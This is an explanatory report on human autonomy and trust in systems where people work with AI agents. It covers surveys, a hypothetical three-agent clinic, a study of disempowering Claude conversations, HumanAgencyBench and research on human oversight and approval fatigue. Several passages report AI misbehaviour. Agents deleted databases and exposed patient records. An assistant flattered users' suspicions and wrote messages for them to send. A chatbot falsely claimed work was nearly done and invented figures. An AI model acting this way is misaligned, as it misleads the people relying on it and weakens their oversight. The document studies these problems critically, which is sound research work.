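# Human autonomy and trust in systems where people and AI agents work together

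## What is a mixed human-AI system, and what is at stake for the people in it?

A mixed human-AI system is a workplace, service or market in which people and AI agents share the work. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools or other systems, without a person directing each step. A mixed system is a kind of socio-technical system, which means that it depends on people, organisations and rules as well as machines to work. Researchers study whether people in these systems keep authority over their own affairs, whether the agents are honest with those who rely on them, and whether anyone has good reason to trust the system as a whole.

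The study of socio-technical systems is older than AI. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) cite research from 1951 that held that the results of work depend on social organisation and technology together. They argue that the benefits of combining people with AI depend on how an organisation arranges roles, incentives, reliance and accountability. If they are right, the same software can serve people well in one office and badly in another. *Self-governing systems* (2025), a political science article, adds that AI components are likely to take over more of the advising, administering and supervising, including supervising people.

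"Agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, show that the leading developers stress different things. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic focuses on a language model directing its own processes and tool use. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) offer a more practical test in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. They count a system as an agent only if it runs in a loop, planning a step, acting, observing the outcome and repeating.

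### From advice to action

A program that suggests a date for an appointment is giving advice, and a mistaken suggestion has no effect until someone accepts it. A program that books the date, detects that the doctor is on leave, books another and texts the patient is acting. Its mistakes may take effect before anyone has checked them, so people have to stop the action midway or correct the result afterwards.

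Whether an agent can do damage directly depends a good deal on its tools, the functions through which it reads or changes things outside itself. Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?* that a faulty system with only reasoning tools can mislead its users but cannot itself act on the world. Agents in live use with stronger tools have deleted working databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Reid and colleagues expect failures to spread through linked agents faster than a person can step in. People may also not know when to step in. Lassiter and Bent describe a study in which users were unsure what their agent could do and what their own role was, and some misjudged when they had to take over.

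Stein, at the UK AI Security Institute, measured the shift towards action by collecting 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. He sorted them into tools for perceiving, reasoning and acting, and found that the share of action tools in total downloads rose from 27% to 65% over that period. Most action tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions are growing fast. About 90% of the downloads are for software work. Downloads are also only a rough proxy for use, and Stein warns that the figures may reflect what developers are trying out more than what organisations run every day.

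### Where agents work in late 2026

Surveys of managers consistently show that AI agents are widely used, but their findings differ on how much authority the agents are given. *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey's yearly survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion are scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. The shares are much lower within any one department. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of all respondents to the same survey are scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 3% in manufacturing.

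EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) gives the higher estimate of how much authority agents have. In its survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, 41% said that their organisations let agents make or approve material decisions, and 60% used agents for customer-facing tasks. The trade publisher PYMNTS found in November that 89% of large US companies use agentic AI, yet only 20% would let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently. The two surveys used different questions and sampled different groups, and EY and McKinsey both advise companies on AI, so none of these percentages deserves much weight alone. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), an academic survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, covered AI of every kind. It found that 69% of firms use AI, but that nine in ten executives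 saw no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years.

Reid and colleagues, who consulted insurers, banks, online marketplaces and start-ups, report that agents inside organisations mostly write code, research questions and organise diaries, where a person or a test can check the output. Customer-facing agents usually have a narrow task and strict limits. Few organisations connect several agents on purpose, although agents working for different people may interact through a shared calendar or document.

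Hospitals follow much the same pattern. The executives in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems scale AI agents* describe mainly administrative uses. At Intermountain Health, agents in the call centre cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments. Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) finds that research consists mostly of technical validation, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, with little testing in routine care. But agents are starting to move from office work towards care. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the institute is extending a voice agent to all eight of its sites after a pilot cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds.

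### A clinic with three agents

A hypothetical clinic uses AI agents somewhat more than is common today. A triage agent reads patients' messages and sorts them by urgency, a scheduling agent assigns appointments and staff shifts, and a letter agent drafts letters to patients and other doctors. People supervise this work, at least in principle: a nurse checks the sorting, the practice manager approves the weekly schedule, and the doctors sign the letters.

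Each of these agents has real counterparts. Duke's voice agent answers a nurse triage line. TechTarget's *Athenahealth expands AI-driven patient engagement capabilities* reports that a supplier of software to medical practices has announced agents that fill cancelled slots and let patients book in plain language. TechTarget's *Agentic AI meets specialty care* describes an orthopaedic practice with 11 surgeons that uses a voice agent to question patients after surgery and write a clinical summary. Patients may soon bring their own agents too. Bruce (2026), in *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*, quotes a hospital's chief AI officer who thinks health systems must either block such agents or build their own.

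Suppose a patient writes that her chest has felt "a bit odd" since she started new tablets. The triage agent marks the message as routine, the scheduling agent finds her a slot in nine days, and the letter agent drafts a friendly confirmation. The nurse has 200 messages and reads only those marked urgent, so she doesn't see this one. The clinic has made a medical decision that the patient can wait nine days, but nobody working there could say when it was made.

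*Judo Agents* (Pirani, Tomazzoli and Spalazzi, 2026) names three things that agents should protect in such a setting, though its wording for them varies. Each has a concrete meaning in the clinic.

Human sovereignty is people's authority to set a system's goals, make its important decisions and take back what they have delegated. In the clinic, the staff decide whether the schedule should favour urgency, waiting time or continuity with one doctor, and they can give the booking back to a receptionist if the agent does it badly. Many organisations may not be able to take work back, as only 65% of those in EY's survey said they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access.

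An agent has relational integrity when it deals honestly and loyally with the people who rely on it and does not damage their relations with one another. If a scheduling agent moves an appointment to fill another gap and the letter to the patient blames "staff illness", the letter is dishonest, and it turns the patient against a receptionist who did nothing wrong. The agent's loyalty is in question if it steers patients towards whatever earns the clinic most while appearing to look after them.

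Systemic trust is trust in a whole arrangement of people, machines and institutions, including the ways it corrects errors. The patient with the odd feeling in her chest doesn't know the triage agent's error rate. She depends on the clinic, and on someone there noticing when a message is missorted. As a goal, systemic trust means she should have good reason to be confident, not just be persuaded to feel that way. EY found that just over half of organisations monitor most or all of their agents live.

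These goals reflect a fear of covert dominance, which Pirani and colleagues call "hidden dominance" and reject. Political philosophers have used domination to mean being subject to a power that can interfere in one's choices and that one cannot control or contest, even if nobody ever uses it. It is covert when the people subject to it do not recognise it, because they cannot see the influence or never noticed the transfer of authority. This can happen in the clinic without anyone intending it. Suppose the manager changes many of the schedules in the first month, a few in the sixth and none in the twelfth. By then she still approves every schedule but no longer knows why the agent ranks patients as it does. If the supplier then changes the ranking in an update, a company that no patient has heard of decides who waits. *Self-governing systems* raises this possibility that an AI system may serve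 as a proxy for people outside the arrangement.

Keeping the agents out of formal decisions would not remove the worry. A surgeon at the orthopaedic practice told TechTarget that "we're not asking the AI to do anything that requires a decision", only to gather information better. That limit is sensible and makes many errors easier to catch, but an agent that chooses the questions and writes the summary still has some influence over what the surgeon decides.

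### When the goals conflict

The three goals can conflict. Suppose the clinic's staff often overrule the scheduling agent, and their changes tend to favour patients who telephone every day or know someone at the desk. If the staff lost the power to overrule the agent, the sickest patients might be seen sooner, including those too polite to complain. This case is hypothetical, as is a similar one in *Self-governing systems*, where an energy-saving agent turns off the lights and heating in an office whose workers want them on.

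One reply is that the clinic can keep its authority at a different level. Staff would lose the power to move a single booking, but the manager could still change the ranking rule or switch the agent off. This would preserve much of the clinic's sovereignty, and hospitals already bind their staff by similar rules. However, it gives no immediate help to a patient whom the rule has ranked wrongly. If the manager cannot change the rule either, the clinic has given up its sovereignty entirely in exchange for better care. Data on waiting times could show how large the gain is, but not whether it justifies the loss of sovereignty.

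"People's authority" is also ambiguous in this case, since it could mean the authority of the staff, the patients or the public that pays for the clinic. A patient who cannot overrule the scheduling agent could not overrule the former receptionist either, but she may have lost someone to argue with.

Telling people that they are dealing with a machine can also make them less cooperative. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Each person played with a human or a bot, and the researchers either told them the truth about their partner or lied. Bots drew out more cooperation than humans did, but this advantage disappeared once players learned that they were facing a bot. A clinic is very different from a game, but a worried patient might likewise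 cooperate less with a triage agent that admits to being software than with one that passes for a nurse. Even so, relational integrity requires the agent to disclose that it is software.

### Autonomy, trust and their near neighbours

Personal autonomy is a person's ability to form their own beliefs and values and to act on them. It can exist without sovereignty, and the reverse is also true, though the two are easy to confuse. A patient may understand her illness, weigh the treatments by her own values and refuse the one she does not want, in a clinic whose scheduling rules neither she nor the staff can change. She has autonomy even though humans have lost sovereignty over the scheduler. The practice manager may be in the opposite position. She can rewrite the rules or shut down all three agents tomorrow, but everything she believes about the patients' needs comes from the triage agent's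 summaries. If those summaries are slanted, she still has full authority over the agents, but the beliefs that guide her decisions are hardly her own.

Trust is the willingness to depend on someone or something that could let you down. Reliance is the observable act of depending, with or without that willingness. A receptionist who distrusts the scheduling agent will still rely on it if the clinic has abolished the appointment book. A doctor may trust the letter agent completely but never use it because she likes writing her own letters. Usage figures are therefore poor evidence of trust. The PYMNTS survey, which found wide adoption but narrow permissions, suggests that whole companies can rely on agents they don't trust.

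Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that justify trust in a person, machine or institution, whereas trust is an attitude of the person who trusts. The nurse may trust a triage agent because its summaries are fluent and confident, even though it regularly misses infections in older patients. The doctors may refuse to use a letter agent that makes fewer mistakes than they do, because it once got a patient's name wrong. More trust would help in the second case and do harm in the first, so increasing trust in an AI system is not a sensible aim until someone has checked how trustworthy the system is.

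"Autonomy" has another meaning when engineers apply it to machines. Reid and colleagues use it to mean the degree to which an agent can decide on and execute actions independently, and Lassiter and Bent use it to mean the capacity to operate without external guidance. In practice, this autonomy depends largely on settings. Stein notes that developers configure voice assistants such as Siri to ask the user at most steps, while a user can set a coding agent to carry out many steps from a single instruction. When the practice manager changes a setting so that the scheduling agent no longer waits for her approval, its autonomy in this sense increases immediately. The change doesn't give the agent values of its own to live by, and reversing it doesn't wrong the agent.

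Giving the machine more autonomy does not necessarily leave people with less. If unsupervised scheduling gives the nurse an extra hour a day to explain treatments, patients may understand their choices better, but they may have nobody to ask about those choices if the clinic cuts the nurse's post because of the time saved.

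## What does it take for a person to stay in charge of their own decisions?

The practice manager in the hypothetical clinic can switch off all three agents, but most of what she believes about her patients comes from one of them. Whether she is still in charge of her decisions depends on what "in charge" means. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition narrow enough to measure and applies it to 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant.

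### Situational disempowerment

The researchers define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. An interaction with an AI system is disempowering to the extent that it moves the person in any of these directions. The researchers use "values" to mean lasting principles that guide someone across many situations, as opposed to passing preferences. In a footnote, they include actions taken on the person's behalf, so the definition covers agents as well as chatbots.

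Their main example is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An assistant might persuade her that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there, so she decides based on false beliefs. Or she may know about the species, but the conversation gradually pressures her into ranking economic need above conservation, which is not what she really thinks. Or she may know the facts and want to protect the forest, but be short of time and ask the assistant to write her public comment, which then misstates her position. An assistant that talked a sincere supporter of the development into opposing it would disempower that person just as much.

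Sharma and colleagues use the word "situational" to limit their claim. They hold that a prisoner, or a patient with a life-threatening diagnosis, can still be empowered within their situation if they understand it and act on their own values. Empowerment in this sense depends on how well people see, judge and act in their circumstances, not on how many options those circumstances leave them.

Losing a skill therefore disempowers people only if they need it to perceive the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is less skilled but no less empowered. Deference isn't disempowering by itself either, since children rightly defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to put themselves under another person's authority. A patient who follows her doctor's advice because the doctor knows more is not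 disempowered. Without these exclusions, almost every tool and every expert would count as disempowering the people who use them.

The condition about beliefs is very broad. A patient who is wrong about the clinic's opening hours has an inaccurate belief, but few people would say she has lost control of her life. Sharma and colleagues partly answer this objection by treating disempowerment as a matter of degree. They also chose their conditions because failing any of them can lead a person to act in ways they later regret, which suggests that a false belief matters only to the extent that it affects a decision.

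### Losing abilities while getting good results

On a rival view, what matters is what people are able to do, even if they are doing well without it. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, define human agency as the capacity to wilfully shape one's future by taking action in one's environment. They relate it to a quantity that researchers in reinforcement learning (the training of software by trial and error) call empowerment. This is the mutual information between an agent's actions *A* and the later states *S* of its environment:

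I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here H(S) is the uncertainty about what will happen, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the agent did. If the agent's actions make no difference to what happens, the quantity is zero, even if the outcome is pleasant.

Suppose a patient's own booking agent has always found her the appointments she would have chosen. After two years, she no longer knows which clinics are nearby or how to reach them, and her own clinic has closed its telephone line. She is not disempowered by Sharma and colleagues' definition, because she knows when her appointments are and the dates suit her. But she has lost a great deal on the capacity view, because she probably wouldn't notice if the agent began to favour clinics that pay its supplier, and would struggle to go elsewhere if she did.

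Sharma and colleagues could answer that the loss of her knowledge will count as soon as she needs that knowledge to see her situation accurately. But then her empowerment depends on the agent's continued good behaviour, and she has no ground for complaint until something has gone wrong. Defenders of the capacity view have a different difficulty, because they must specify which losses matter. People may forget how to do any task they delegate, and someone who had to keep up every ability would have little time to use them.

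A middle position seems more plausible than either. Losing an ability matters when people need it to catch mistakes by whoever does the task for them, or to manage without that help. Most people don't need to navigate by the stars for either purpose, but the patient does need to know the local clinics.

The two accounts also suit different goals. Situational empowerment is close to personal autonomy. Human sovereignty includes the authority to take back what one has delegated, which is possible only if someone still remembers how to do the task. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over a whole society, might happen with or without much situational disempowerment.

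### What 1.5 million conversations showed

A chat transcript rarely reveals a person's authentic values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and also explains her illness to her, and so has the potential to disempower her even if he never does. They counted potential for disempowerment where Claude's answers could distort a user's beliefs, and where users handed over moral judgements or value-laden actions. Someone who hands over many such decisions and is rightly content with all of them would still get a high rating, so in this respect the measure is closer to the capacity view than the definition is.

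The conversations came from 12 to 19 December 2025, and about 60% of them were with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations that had negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones, or in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then used written criteria to rate each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic was mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot was severe. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from these ratings and from machine-written summaries of groups of conversations.

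Anthropic's own summary of the work gives the approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Handing over actions is the most common pattern at the lower levels and the rarest at the severe level. Sharma and colleagues estimate that if people had 100 million chatbot conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs. For this estimate, they assume that other assistants resemble Claude, although they expect rates to differ between providers.

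Actual disempowerment was harder to detect, because users had to show it within the same conversation, for instance by writing that they regretted sending a message. The researchers found signs of actual distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These are roughly one in ten of the conversations flagged for moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and one in fifty of those flagged for actions. They found no actual distortion of value judgements, but people who don't notice that their values have shifted are unlikely to report it. They think their figures are probably a lower bound, since most people who regret a message have no reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

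Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind (Anthropic's summary puts it at about 9.5%), as did 5% to 6% of those on health and wellness. The rate was close to zero in software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone asking about a marriage or an illness.

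In the flagged conversations, Claude seldom invented falsehoods. More often, it emphatically agreed with something the user already suspected, frequently about what another person was thinking, and the user built on that agreement. When users delegated actions to Claude, it typically wrote complete messages for them to send to partners or relatives, sometimes with instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. Some users later wrote "it wasn't me".

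Both potential and actual disempowerment tended to be more common when people treated the AI as an authority, were emotionally attached to it, depended on it to get through the day, or were in a vulnerable state. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability.

Anthropic stresses that the users actively asked for verdicts and scripts, and usually accepted them with little resistance. That seems accurate, but it does not settle who is responsible, because the company that trains an assistant has a large say in whether it writes a finished break-up message or first asks what the person wants to happen.

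### Rising rates and satisfied users

Sharma and colleagues studied change over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, because Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after a limited period. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal topics cannot fully explain the rise. The rise coincided with the release of new Claude models but continued gradually over several months.

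This increase is weaker evidence of a trend than it looks. As models improve, fewer people may bother to complain about simple failures, so personal conversations would make up more of the feedback even if nothing else had changed. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to any one cause. Anthropic says at one point in its summary that the rate of potentially disempowering conversations is increasing, but feedback from users who chose to give it cannot establish that.

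Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. Approval was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own, but above average when they had apparently come to hold false beliefs. This would make sense if people can often recognise an action they regret but not a false belief, since they would no longer hold the belief if they recognised it as false.

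The approval matters because developers use human ratings to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program used in training to predict which answers people will prefer. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw an assistant into taking over, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to pick the best. Its choices were about as disempowering as answers picked without it. On this evidence, the training signal doesn't strongly encourage disempowerment, although the raw approval figures might suggest that it does. It doesn't reliably discourage it either. The program that graded the answers was inconsistent, and sometimes graded identical advice differently because one version added "but you know best".

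The study has several other weaknesses. Two of its four authors gave Anthropic as their affiliation, including Sharma, who designed and ran all the analysis, and an Anthropic model rated the conversations of other Anthropic models. The results are not flattering to the company, and the researchers have published their prompts so that others can rate other assistants the same way. But the conversations are private, so outsiders cannot check these ratings. The researchers compared a sample with human judgements and report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ones. The scale has four levels, so the two would count as agreeing if one rating was "moderate" and the other "severe". Severe cases are so rare that even a small share of mistaken ratings could change their number considerably.

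The study also cannot show that Claude caused anything. A man who is already convinced that his colleagues are plotting against him may look for agreement wherever he can get it, and nobody knows what he would have believed without the chatbot. The study analysed each conversation separately, so it would miss any effect that built up over months. Finally, the data come from a consumer chatbot and provide little direct evidence about agents in a workplace, where the person affected may never see the conversation.

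### Feeling in control

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day. Between April and June 2025, they collected diaries, interviewed participants and observed people in their homes and offices. Participants most often reported feeling more able to shape their own lives. They felt better at completing tasks, thinking clearly, managing their emotions and dealing with other people. Fewer felt better able to deal with large institutions, but a parent in Singapore whose son needed autism support said they could now judge clinicians' expertise.

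These people mostly kept using chatbots despite their mistakes. One American business owner had asked a chatbot for a presentation to investors. It repeatedly assured her that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She went on using it because she felt it had helped her escape a religious cult and make far more of her abilities. A medical student who had received invented investment figures said his trust could not be broken because he "never had it in the first place". He relied on the chatbot without trusting it, which supports the distinction between trust and reliance.

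The participants whose lives were least stable reported the largest gains, while Sharma and colleagues found more potential for disempowerment among vulnerable users. These findings could both be true, since people with little other support have the most to gain from a chatbot and the fewest ways to check what it tells them. One woman in the ethnographic study said AI had helped her leave an unfaithful boyfriend. Many of the flagged Claude conversations were also about relationships, and some users ended a relationship based on the assistant's verdict. Transcripts of her case and theirs might look much the same. Whether a person was in charge depends on whether the judgement was really their own, which neither an automated rating nor the person's satisfaction can prove.

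Some participants had doubts. An American who used AI to analyse data caught himself wanting to ask it for a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb". Beacock and colleagues warn that a feeling of agency may not bring lasting ability or real power. They studied only regular users, so they would have missed people who had tried chatbots and given up. Four of the nine authors work for Google, which makes a chatbot.

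### What people want to delegate and what they want to keep

For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 adults in the United States who had used AI before, between April and July 2026. Each respondent rated nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, by how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole thing, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it).

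Travel had the highest average at 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. Physical health scored 1.95 and mental health 1.51. Respondents wanted AI to do nothing in 32% of answers about mental-health tasks, compared with 10% for travel. Across all tasks, they favoured handing over everything in only 15% of answers. They trusted a human worker and a human-AI team about equally, and both more than an AI agent alone.

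People who trusted the agent more wanted to delegate more, even after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Those who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted to delegate less, though this association was much weaker. Privacy concerns were not independently associated with how much people wanted to delegate. The link with fulfilment suggests that some people want to keep a task for the sake of doing it. They would lose something even if an agent did the task perfectly, and an evaluation based only on results would miss that loss.

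Wheeler and colleagues also asked how people wanted AI to do a task, and concluded that many want "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work but people keep authority over the important decisions. One respondent wanted an agent to find suitable appointment times but ask for approval before confirming any of them. But only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly asked for review, approval or the final say. Far more asked for help or collaboration (66%) or for the AI to carry out the task itself (48%), and some asked for both. For appointment scheduling, 77% wanted the agent to carry out the task. People may not mention their right to approve because they take it for granted, but the survey provides only modest evidence that they insist on it.

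The respondents were judging imaginary agents, and 62% of them already had a positive attitude towards AI. An earlier audit by Shao and colleagues (2025), which Wheeler and colleagues summarise, covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI agents, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human agency than experts thought technically necessary. The workers were not necessarily mistaken, because experts can judge whether a task needs a person but not whether the person wants to give it up.

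### Do assistants leave decisions to people?

HumanAgencyBench tests the behaviour of the assistants themselves. Sturgeon and colleagues selected six behaviours that they consider supportive of human agency:

- asking a clarifying question when a request lacks crucial information
- not steering users away from their stated values
- correcting misinformation that users have not asked about
- leaving important life decisions to the user
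- helping students to learn instead of giving them the answer
- declining to become a user's partner, close friend or professional adviser

The researchers had the language model GPT-4.1 write 3,000 candidate test questions for each behaviour, using a few handwritten examples and a randomly chosen social setting. GPT-4.1 also rated the candidates, and the researchers kept the best 2,000. They grouped these into 500 clusters by meaning and took the most central question from each, which gave 500 questions for each behaviour and 3,000 in total. Another model, o3, marked the assistants' replies. Each reply started with ten points and lost points for each listed fault. In the learning test, for example, a reply lost seven points for giving away the final answer.

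The 25 assistants averaged between 24% and 42% on the six behaviours. Scores differed widely between developers, and no developer did well on all six. Anthropic's models were the most supportive overall and scored 59.5% on leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 42.5% for Google's, 30.3% for Meta's, 26.1% for OpenAI's and 17.8% for xAI's. But Anthropic's models scored lowest on respecting users' stated values, at 25.1%, compared with 56.2% for Meta's. When asked to make an important decision, the assistants typically expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action anyway.

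Developers have since replaced these models, the most recent of which were GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, so the scores are a poor guide to current products, but they show how quickly behaviour can change. Twelve of the older models scored below 10% on asking clarifying questions, while the newest four scored between 62% and 81%. Scores for keeping social boundaries fell from around 90% for models in the Claude 3.5 series to 12.7% for their successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. More capable models evidently did not always support human agency better.

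Some of the tests also rest on debatable judgements. Sturgeon and colleagues wanted to test respect for users' values without raising moral controversies, so they invented users who cared deeply about oddities such as palindromes and had to weigh them against ordinary benefits such as money. An assistant lost points for steering the user towards the money, though a good friend might well do the same. In the decision test, the simulated user asked the assistant to choose and gave reasons. Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, following the assistant's advice would not necessarily disempower such a person, and refusing to give any could be paternalistic.

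o3's marking was fairly robust. Three other models ranked the assistants in almost the same order, and o3 agreed more closely with the average of 468 human raters than individual raters did. But the raters often disagreed with one another, so there was no firm standard for judging o3. Every test consisted of a single exchange in English with an invented user. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against developers treating the scores as a target.

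### What sovereignty requires of an agent

People can keep authority over goals, important decisions and delegated work only if agents behave in certain ways. No study has yet shown that agents that behave this way keep people in charge.

People cannot set an agent's goals if the agent guesses them. Suppose the practice manager tells the scheduling agent to "fill the gaps next week". The agent could move patients who are waiting for a particular doctor or call in those with the most urgent complaints, and this choice determines who waits. It should ask her which she wants. It should not ask about everything, because each question takes time, and Sturgeon and colleagues note that experienced users may prefer a quick answer based on reasonable assumptions. It should ask when the answer would change what it does and a wrong guess would be hard to correct.

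People keep the authority to make important decisions only if an agent returns choices that depend on values to them. One such choice is how many urgent cases the triage agent may miss to spare the nurse false alarms, even if it appears in the software as a number between 0 and 1. The agent can still help by setting out the options and saying what it would recommend and on what assumptions, then leaving the decision to the staff. If the manager then tells it to use its own judgement, she has exercised her authority, provided she knew what she was delegating. The person who asked a chatbot to write a public comment about a forest could also keep her authority by checking that the draft expressed her view before she sent it.

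Authority over an agent is of little use if its mistakes can't be undone by the time someone finds them. An agent should therefore prefer steps that people can undo, and ask before taking any that they can't. For example, the scheduling agent could hold a new slot provisionally and keep the old one open until the patient agrees. It can't unsend a text message, and once another patient has taken the old slot, moving the first patient back will harm the second. In *EEFA*, a proposed framework for evaluating agents, Pallikala and Hariprasad (2026) suggest giving an agent tasks that include an irreversible action, such as deleting a file or sending an email, to see whether it asks for confirmation. They also suggest interrupting an agent halfway through a task to see whether it lets the user intervene. They have not yet tried these tests on any agent.

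Finally, people must be able to take back what they have delegated, and this depends on the organisation as much as on the agent. The scheduling agent has to stop when told to, give up its access and leave a record of pending bookings that a person can read. Somebody at the clinic must also still know how to book appointments. If the clinic has dismissed its receptionist and nobody else knows which patients need a longer slot or an interpreter, the manager can switch the agent off but will probably soon have to switch it back on.

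## Can people effectively oversee AI agents?

The practice manager can stop the scheduling agent, but this protects patients only if someone notices when the agent needs to be stopped. Human oversight means monitoring, approving, correcting or stopping what an automated system does. Lawmakers and software companies rely on it as a safeguard. Experiments so far suggest that people oversee agents badly when they have to approve many small actions, and that a better interface helps only a little.

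### From operator to observer

Engineers graded the division of control between people and machines long before AI agents existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment from a distance. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that remains for the user. In the clinic, they might look like this:

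| User's role | How the scheduling agent works | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The receptionist plans and books, and the agent suggests free slots when asked | Constant attention and knowledge of the whole task |
| Collaborator | The two divide the bookings, and she can take over the agent's share | Frequent attention and a sense of what the agent does well |
| Consultant | The agent plans the week and asks the manager for her preferences | Attention when consulted, expertise and clear priorities |
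| Approver | The agent asks only before specified risky steps, such as cancelling an appointment | Quick judgement and enough context to foresee the consequences |
| Observer | The agent runs alone while the manager watches a log | Long, uneventful watching and the ability to recognise a rare failure |

The later roles take less of the user's time but require almost as much knowledge. A receptionist who books every appointment learns the doctors' habits as she works. An approver needs to know those habits to judge whether a patient's appointment can be moved, but has fewer chances to learn them. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an approver has to assess each decision as an expert would while keeping track of the agent's plan and its earlier actions.

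Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice, since developers can make even a very capable agent ask before every action. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, add that the choice should depend on what the agent can change. An agent that reads new legislation and posts briefings may need only an observer, because it cannot alter an official record. They would be much more reluctant to leave an agent alone if it submits final filings that take a formal appeal to reverse. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if such an agent asks for approval only after acting, it is just notifying the user.

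In practice, people move between these roles. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025. The developers set limits before a task, planned it with the agent and reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent work, and most never chose to read its reasoning. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. All 17 used agents regularly, so less experienced people probably find oversight harder.

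Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely participants checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, the consequences of the action and the time available. Most of these are good reasons to check more or less closely, but an action is no safer when people have less time to check it.

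### How overseeing wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from Bainbridge's 1983 essay *Ironies of automation*, which was about industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge observed that the more an automated system can do, the less practice its human operator gets, so the operator is least prepared in the cases that matter most, when the system fails and the operator has to step in. Mitchell and colleagues extend this argument to AI agents and describe several kinds of decline, some much better supported by evidence than others.

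The best evidence concerns approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop paying attention to what they approve. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Perplexity and Anthropic regard it as a core weakness of asking people to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

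In an experiment by Anthropic, a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with an AI agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

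These numbers are striking, but Anthropic was about to replace manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review commands badly. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have done them little harm. Developers might look harder at a command that could erase their own work. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, some of the decline might reflect differences between testers who saw few requests and those who saw many.

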